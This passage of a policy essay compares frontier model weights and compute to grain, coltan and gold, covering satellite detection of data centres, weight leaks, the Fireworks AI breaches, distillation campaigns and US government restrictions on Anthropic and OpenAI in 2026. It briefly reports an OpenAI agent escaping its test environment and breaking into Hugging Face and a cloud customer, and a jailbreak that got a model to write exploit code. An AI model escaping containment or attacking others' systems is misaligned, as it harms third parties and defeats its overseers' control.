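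Chips fall behind newer ones more slowly than models do. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that continues, the world's total will eventually grow at the same rate, and an owner who adds nothing will see his share fall to about 40% of its starting level in a year. This decline is a little slower than Emberson's seven-month doubling time implied. Chips can also run new models, so a data centre stays useful through several generations of them.

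### What an outsider can see and count

A small research organisation can now find a large part of the world's AI compute using public sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the total on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. This compute is in about 100 data centres, mostly in the United States.

The researchers start from news reports, company announcements and satellite images. A modern AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of large cooling fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling system can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5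 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. They expect their estimate of a site's computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

These estimates can also be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, analysts first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

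Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an agreement on AI, judges that facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite. Matching that power takes about 4,000 of the chips used in Colossus 2, which fit in 55 racks and draw less than 9 megawatts. But Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. Governments have better satellites and can demand sales records, so they might find most sites of this size, but the study's threshold looks too low for anyone else. These sites will also get harder to find as chips improve and the same computing power fits in fewer racks.

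*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater, or one that was well hidden and kept under strict secrecy. A very large site would be much harder to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that hundreds of thousands of chips need as much power as a small city, and that the transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images.

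Whether a thief can stay hidden depends on the size of his operation. Satellites will not find him if he runs a stolen model on one rack, but if he sells access from 7,000 chips, he has the equivalent of nearly 18,000 H100s, which is above the threshold.

Finding a data centre is also easier than finding out what it produces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that satellite images can be used to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is using a site or how much of it. A data centre's average power use is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity. The number of tokens a chip can produce also varies more than its raw computing speed would suggest. An outsider who has counted the chips, like a tax collector who has measured a field but hasn't seen the harvest, could therefore charge a fixed sum per chip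 more easily than a share of the output.

### The five assets side by side

The table puts weights and compute next to the three goods from the historical studies.

| Question | Grain | Coltan | Gold | Model weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a taker carry it away? | Yes, by cart | Yes, with porters and planes | Yes, in a pocket | Yes, usually in under an hour on a fast line | Racks yes, the site no |
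| Can anyone hide it? | Hard once it is in a granary | Hard | Easy | Easy | Nearly impossible for the largest sites, easy for a single rack |
| Can an outsider measure the yield? | Yes, after the harvest | Yes, by the sack | Hardly | Only from the operator's records or revenue | Capacity yes, output no |
| Does the owner lose it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the owner loses exclusive use | Yes |
| Is it useful without other inputs? | Yes, as food | No, it needs processing | Yes, as money | No, it needs chips and skilled staff | No, it needs power, cooling and a model, which can be free |
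| How fast does it lose value? | Slowly in storage | The ore keeps, but its price can collapse | Very slowly | The lead over free models lasts about two to six months | The owner's share of world capacity more than halves in a year |

Model weights are most like gold and compute is most like coltan, though both comparisons fail in important ways. Neither asset matches grain, which is exposed to both thieves and tax collectors.

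### Where weights differ from gold

Stolen weights are hard to sell because the thief can copy them any number of times, so a buyer can't know how many other people have bought them. There are also few possible buyers, since most people lack the servers and staff to profit from a frontier model. A Congolese miner, by contrast, can sell gold in any large city.

Gold is also valuable in any quantity, even the two grams a miner might smuggle out, but a tenth of a model's weights is worth almost nothing to a thief.

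Model weights are harder for their owner to hide than gold is for a miner. A miner can keep a find secret, but a developer with many customers has to load copies of the model onto many racks, some in buildings owned by other companies. Quite a few people therefore know where the weights are, even though the file isn't visible from a satellite.

### Where compute differs from coltan

Coltan deposits can't be moved, so armed groups could count on miners coming back to the same hillside. A data centre can't be moved either, but its owner can choose a different site for the next one. The builders of Colossus 2 put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get permission to run them sooner. A large site can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so owners can shift new capacity away from a demanding ruler fairly quickly.

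A coltan mine also requires less from whoever takes it over than a data centre does. The miners supply the labour, and the new controller can sell the ore without the previous one's help. A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity, and new chips every year to keep up with its rivals. Someone who seized one by force would depend on suppliers who could refuse to deal with him. A government that already controls the local power grid and has normal relations with the suppliers would have much less trouble.

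On a path in eastern Congo, the armed group could stop whoever was carrying the sack, but with compute it can be unclear whom to tax or command. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how companies increasingly lease the data centres they use from developers and investment funds, which borrow from banks and private lenders. The chips are also beginning to have separate owners. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner.

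Uninstalled chips are more like gold, valuable and easy to hide. At $4 million for a rack of 72, each chip and its share of the rack is worth about $55,000, and a box of chips looks like any other box of electronics. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI, enough to buy about 750 of these racks. Large working data centres are therefore easier to detect than uninstalled chips.

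Governments that want to control compute can act before the chips disperse, because so few companies make them. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest. Sastry and colleagues found similar bottlenecks earlier in the supply chain, in chip fabrication and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. No armed group in Congo could control the coltan supply this way, because most of the world's coltan came from elsewhere. But the chip supply chain crosses several countries, so no single government controls all of it.

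## The record of theft: stolen weights, leaks and copying through outputs

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, only of other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Yet a thief who reached a frontier model's file could copy it in an hour or so and gain a few months' advantage over everyone without one. If that is enough to attract thieves, some might have succeeded by now.

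As of the end of 2026, no company or government appears to have confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model. But in November, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, admitted that intruders had accessed some of its customers' unfinished models.

Bengio and colleagues presumably had frontier models in mind, because at least one smaller company had already had weights stolen. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold story and image generators, and the files that then circulated online included the weights of its image model. Hobbyists used them to build free image generators. NovelAI stayed in business and trained new models.

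### Why a clean record proves little

A thief who keeps quiet may be able to steal the next model by the same route, and the owner may never notice the copying.

Victims also have reasons to keep breaches quiet. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, but not into the systems that held its models. Executives told the staff that April but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach became public only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. Governments may also know of thefts they don't disclose, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

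How much the lack of known thefts should reassure us depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that someone has stolen a frontier model. Hearing of no case should lower that estimate to about 9% if the public would hear of 90% of such thefts, but only to 44% if it would hear of 20%.

The right figure depends on the thief. Someone who posts the weights online or tries to sell them widely reveals the theft, so the absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that no such thief has taken a frontier model. It is very poor evidence that no intelligence service has taken one and is running it on a single rack.

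### Leaks by people who had permission

The best-known leaks of language models happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how he had assessed the risks. In July Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2. Meta may have planned this anyway, but publishing the weights is the way out that the theory suggests for a company that earns its money in other ways.

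In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing open-weight models. The head of the French company Mistral said Miqu was an old Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer. Mistral let the file stay online.

Neither leaker seems to have asked for money, and neither Meta nor Mistral turned to a protector. Both companies had already shared these weights with outsiders, so they can't have valued secrecy much. A developer that lost its best private model would probably react differently.

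### Insiders and the courts

Employees have taken technical secrets that are at least as useful to a competitor as a single model. From 2022 to 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. He was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies at the time. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

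Other disputes have stayed between companies and their former staff. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

In both cases the victim relied on protection that already existed. Google did not have to accept government control of its models to have Ding prosecuted. But Ding lived in California, where the FBI could arrest him. The courts would have been much less useful against someone who committed the same theft from another country.

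### Criminals who wanted access

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes the breaches that came closest to weight theft. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. In early October, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into some customer accounts. On October 24, intruders broke in again through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's machines.

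In its first public notice, on October 9, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had reached model data, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. A month later, the company acknowledged that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts. Even a company that is investigating and reporting a breach can take weeks to learn that weights were involved.

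The breach reached model weights, but it falls well short of the theft of a frontier model. The incomplete models were presumably customers' own versions of existing models, since adapting models is part of Fireworks' business, and access to them doesn't prove that anyone copied them or found a use for them.

The intruders were probably after money instead. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money and linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a business's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

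Stolen access is more useful to an ordinary criminal than stolen weights, because a stolen login lets him use both the model and the chips that run it, and the victim gets the bill. Unlike copying a file, this theft quickly costs the victim money, so the victim is likely to notice.

Much of the damage from the Fireworks breaches fell on other businesses. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders saw chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a productivity software company. A chain of intrusions at the coding company Cursor began with a stolen Fireworks access key, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). On October 29 the attacker put a malicious copy of an Anthropic programming tool in Cursor's online marketplace, exposing up to 5,000 developers.

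Fireworks hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks and notified law enforcement. According to 杨, it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading some datasets themselves and moved some training work to isolated machines. Notion stopped using Fireworks. Neither Claims Journal nor Greig mentions a ransom demand, though a company that had paid for silence would be unlikely to disclose it.

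Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent system escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also reached the assets of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. The theories of bandits and rulers don't cover valuable assets that can themselves attack others. An incident like this gives a government a reason to control the developer because the model is dangerous to others, not because it is easy to steal.

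### Copying through outputs

Distillation, or training one model on another model's answers, is the kind of taking with the most public evidence. This may be partly because it is easier to detect. The company doing it usually gets the answers from the developer's own service, so the developer can look back through its records.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese laboratories, and Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. The accounts Anthropic counted averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked like those of busy but ordinary customers.

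The US government made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

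The most detailed accusation is a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

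According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to its scale, the evasion of safeguards and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

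Some details of the advisory look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek copied other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain part of the list, but not the dates. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had made its weights publicly downloadable. These slips do not undermine the main accusation, because three developers had reported similar campaigns seven months earlier.

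It is harder to judge the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 0.1% of the total. But the agencies describe text that teaches particular skills, such as reasoning and software engineering. Developers use such text late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference.

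A year earlier, DeepSeek had denied a much narrower version of the agencies' accusation. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that their training data came from the web and therefore included some text that OpenAI's models had written.

Unlike the theft of a file, distillation is cheap and usually earns the developer some money. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for the output of Claude Sonnet 4, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, which is very little compared with what the developer spent on the model.

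A copier can also come back for each new model. The agencies say that Moonshot's sources ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the much newer Claude Fable 5, and that it used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But repeated copying requires a developer that keeps improving its models and selling access to them, so the copier, like Olson's settled bandit, would lose if the producer went out of business. Unlike the bandit, the copier cannot keep others from taking too. If the agencies are right, six companies were copying from the same few models at once.

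Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights. Anyone could download them, along with whatever Kimi K3 had learned from Anthropic's private model, and no protector could get them back.

The companies' reliance on distillation also suggests that they had not stolen the weights. With a copy of Claude they could have generated as much text as they wanted on their own chips, without false accounts or intermediaries. We can infer little from this about whether Chinese intelligence services had stolen the weights, since they might not share a stolen model with commercial laboratories.

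### What the developers did about it

American developers had already closed their services to users in China and required some customers to prove their identity. Lawfare describes how middlemen get around these checks by using false documents or recruiting real people in poor countries to pass them. The middlemen's customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The ban therefore supports a black market by turning away people who only want to use the model, and their ordinary requests make the distillers harder to detect.

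The agencies recommended that developers watch for suspicious patterns of use and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied text is worth less. The altered answers would also harm any honest customer whom the developer mistook for a distiller.

The agencies also recommended that developers, cloud companies and resellers share intelligence with each other. A distiller who spreads his requests over several providers may look harmless to each of them, so the pattern appears only when they compare records. Olson's reasoning about small groups suggests that a handful of large developers could organise this sharing themselves. But the agencies still had to urge it in September 2026, which suggests that companies were not yet sharing enough.

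The government can give companies information they cannot collect themselves. In April the Trump administration planned to share intelligence about distillation with American companies and work on best practices, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

### Whether takers brought a protector

The order of events in 2026 partly fits the argument that theft leads owners to seek protection. Developers, whose own defences had not stopped the copying, reported it in February. The White House took up the complaint in April, and the security agencies named the companies in September. But publicising an attack is different from asking for protection, and the administration had its own reasons to take an interest because it was competing with China.

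So far the protection has consisted mostly of accusations and advice. The agencies marked their advisory for sharing without restriction, so developers could use it without paying or obeying anyone, unlike the protection that Tilly's racketeers and the Sicilian Mafia sold. There is no public sign that a government has demanded anything from a developer specifically in return for protection against theft or distillation, though such a demand could be for a favourable contract or early access to a model and would be hard to recognise.

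Proposals for stronger action mainly target the takers. The law and security publication Just Security argues that private technical defences have not been enough. It recommends sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist whose members cannot receive American technology without a licence. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That rule would restrict American users of Chinese models. It might also give the developers who complained what Lane calls a protection rent, because their customers would have fewer cheap alternatives.

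Tilly's warning that rulers exaggerate foreign threats is somewhat relevant here. The April memo came shortly before a planned trip to Beijing, where Trump was expected to seek economic concessions, so the accusation was useful whether or not it was true. The administration hardly invented the threat, since the developers had described it first. But the developers also had a reason to promote the claim, because distillation helps explain why cheaper competitors are so close behind them.

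The thefts and leaks therefore support the argument's second step, that valuable models attract people who try to take them, much better than its later steps. These people wanted outputs, logins and engineering knowledge at least as much as weights. Most owners responded by suing, hiring security firms, tightening access or taking no visible action, and none of these cases led a government to take over a model.

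Distillation is an especially poor reason for a government to take over a developer. Moving the weights into a guarded government facility would not stop distillation while the public could still buy the model's answers. To stop it, the government would have to limit who could use the model, which would also reduce the income that makes the developer worth taxing.

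## The record of state control over models: the United States in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, three days after their release. It did this without seizing the weights. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its newest model at the government's request. Both companies sell access to their models, and that access turned out to be easy for a government to control.

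### A contract and a blacklist

Anthropic's dispute with the government began over a $200 million contract it signed in July 2025 with the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

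In February 2026 the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The law dates from the Korean War, when the government needed steel and ships, and jhallard notes that it is still unclear how it could have applied here. Instead of invoking the law, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology (PPC Land, 2026), and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

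Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic about $200 million. The designation was a much bigger threat because it also restricted what defence contractors could do with Claude. Anthropic argued in court that the government's measures could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the designations. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her view that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", and that the measures instead appeared "designed to punish" the company. Lin's order (2026) left the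 department free to switch to another supplier. In August the San Francisco court ruled that the designation Lin had blocked was unlawful.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national-security work, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

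The department wanted to use a model without its maker's conditions, and the danger it described came from the maker, not from thieves. The dispute therefore supports the rival explanation that states seek control over AI for their own reasons.

### A voluntary review

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from wide release. The White House responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

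Under the order, a developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order also makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Three days later, a presidential memorandum directed the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the closest the government came to offering protection against thieves, and it asked for no payment. The review may create a new target, since the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal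 systems could attract malicious actors.

### How a letter took two models offline

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on June 12.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the company had 90 minutes to act. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,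 so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

To do this, the government only had to know which company ran the models. It did not have to find, copy or guard the weights. In eastern Congo, an armed group could tax coltan by waiting on the path from the mine. The only path to a private model runs through the developer's service or its cloud partners, and the developer can close it within hours. The government could have done the same to a model that was impossible to steal. The letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

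Anthropic also had a great deal to lose. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, so a 1% fall would have cost its owners almost $10 billion, about 48 times the value of the Pentagon contract. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Anthropic complied that evening, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the reported flaw justified recalling the model.

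On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Even a short shutdown wastes much of a model's advantage over its competitors when that advantage fades quickly. Suppose the advantage falls steadily from release to nothing after three months, as in the earlier example. Fable 5 was offline for most of its first three weeks, when its advantage was greatest, so it lost about a third of its total advantage. Anthropic probably lost a much smaller share of its revenue, since customers could still use its older models.

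### Security or retaliation

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. They had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

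*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak made a cyberweapon possible, while Anthropic thought the jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

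Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had done something dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban did not stop anyone from getting this particular ability. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it was testing its own product.

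The government's concern was reasonable even if the reported flaw was small. Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous to release widely, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters. The company had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Officials who hear of a first breach can't immediately know how far it goes. This could justify a pause of a few days while experts investigated. It is harder to justify cutting off every foreigner, including those working on the safeguards, for 18 days.

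Critics suspected that the order had another motive. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the government has repeatedly singled out one company for arbitrary punishment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

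But two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, so retaliation alone is an unlikely explanation. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive had already resisted requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, which may be why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request. If refusing a request brings an order backed by criminal penalties, the next company has little reason to refuse.

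The stated fear also partly fits the argument about theft. Officials said they acted because foreign powers might take something valuable from the models. But they feared that those powers would use the models through ordinary accounts, which better security for the weights would not have prevented.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, which mostly governs goods and technical information that leave the country. Telling a foreigner in the United States about controlled technology can also count as an export. The department can immediately require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.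 No earlier letter had been as broad as this one, which covered all foreigners everywhere.

Rozenshtein thinks the order's legality depends on what it was meant to control. The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so a rule about weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but that would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters did not work. A ban on any use of the model has the weakest basis, because export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. Despite these problems, Rozenshtein considers the legal authority for the order plausible, and much stronger than the basis for the supply chain designation.

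*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in *Harvard Law Review*, is more sceptical. It notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. The regulations also require a "release" of technology, and the department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Officials might reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. But the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The government might have had a stronger case under a rule that listed model weights as a controlled item. The Biden administration had written one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

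Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of suing. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. Just Security had published an argument that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to require permits without statutory backing. But the companies complied before a court could decide whether they had to.

This is more likely to happen again because models become obsolete quickly. The appeals court took until late September to rule on a dispute that began in February, and in seven months even a slow open-weight competitor can match a private model. A developer may win a final judgment only after its model is obsolete. Lin's temporary order came within four weeks of Trump's directive, which is quick for a court but still close to a third of a three-month lead.

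### Licensing in practice

On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported the administration had approved a broad release.

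In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to a licensing system in which the president decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them, though no statute gives him this power. Conner sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The center is a liberal think tank and strongly critical of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

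A real licensing system would give developers more to rely on, since it would normally publish the conditions for approval and offer some way to appeal. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not release it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

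Some secrecy is justified because a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. But Tech Policy Press points out that officials could publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. Export rules for chips already work similarly, with public limits on processor speed.

Whatever the framework requires, it has not visibly stopped the flow of new models. Artificial Analysis counted four Google releases in seven weeks in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the government reviewed all four without causing much delay or decided that not all of them were covered.

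### What the government gained and who could object

Whether this control was predatory depends on what the government extracted and who could limit it. There is no public sign that the government took money from Anthropic or OpenAI in return for letting them release their models, but it did get services and information.

Lutnick wrote in a letter of June 30 that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, advance copies of its threat reports, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two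 years of earlier cooperation. Of these commitments, the compute is the closest to a tax paid in kind, but Anthropic did not say how much it would provide.

These gains are modest, and most serve the stated purpose of security. The open-ended condition attached to them is more worrying. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The government therefore doesn't need to demand anything large at first, because it can ask again before each new model.

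Several people and institutions did push back:

- Courts blocked Trump's directive for a time and overturned one of the two designations. They did not rule on the June order before it ended.
- Members of Congress asked questions. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick on June 18 about this new use of export controls, and several senators later wrote to the administration about the secret framework. Letters like these do not oblige officials to do anything.
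- Investors and customers had some influence without going to court. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Competition both increased and limited the government's power over AI companies. OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work the day after the government moved against Anthropic in February, so the department could punish one supplier and still have another. Foreign competitors limited that power, because every week that an American model stays off the market gives customers abroad a reason to try a Chinese one. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate switch aimed at allies.

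Voters can remove a government that abuses its control over AI, but only if they find out about the abuse and the election is fair. Conner imagines an administration secretly approving one party's national committee for early access to a powerful new model, but not the other's. Nobody has reported this happening, but the example shows why secret control over models would be harder to correct at the polls than an unpopular tax.

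The word "predatory" fits the February designation better than the June order. In February the government wanted a supplier to give up its conditions, and when the supplier refused, it went well beyond cancelling the contract. In June the government had a plausible public purpose and ended the restrictions after getting mostly safety commitments. But the limits on the government were weaker in June, because it acted through private letters and settled the matter before a court could examine its evidence. A future administration with worse motives could use the same procedure.

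The procedure may also make models less safe, because companies may be less open about flaws if openness risks a recall. Public accounts still conflict over whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the settlement produced no published standard for what triggered the ban or what ended it.

### China's draft controls

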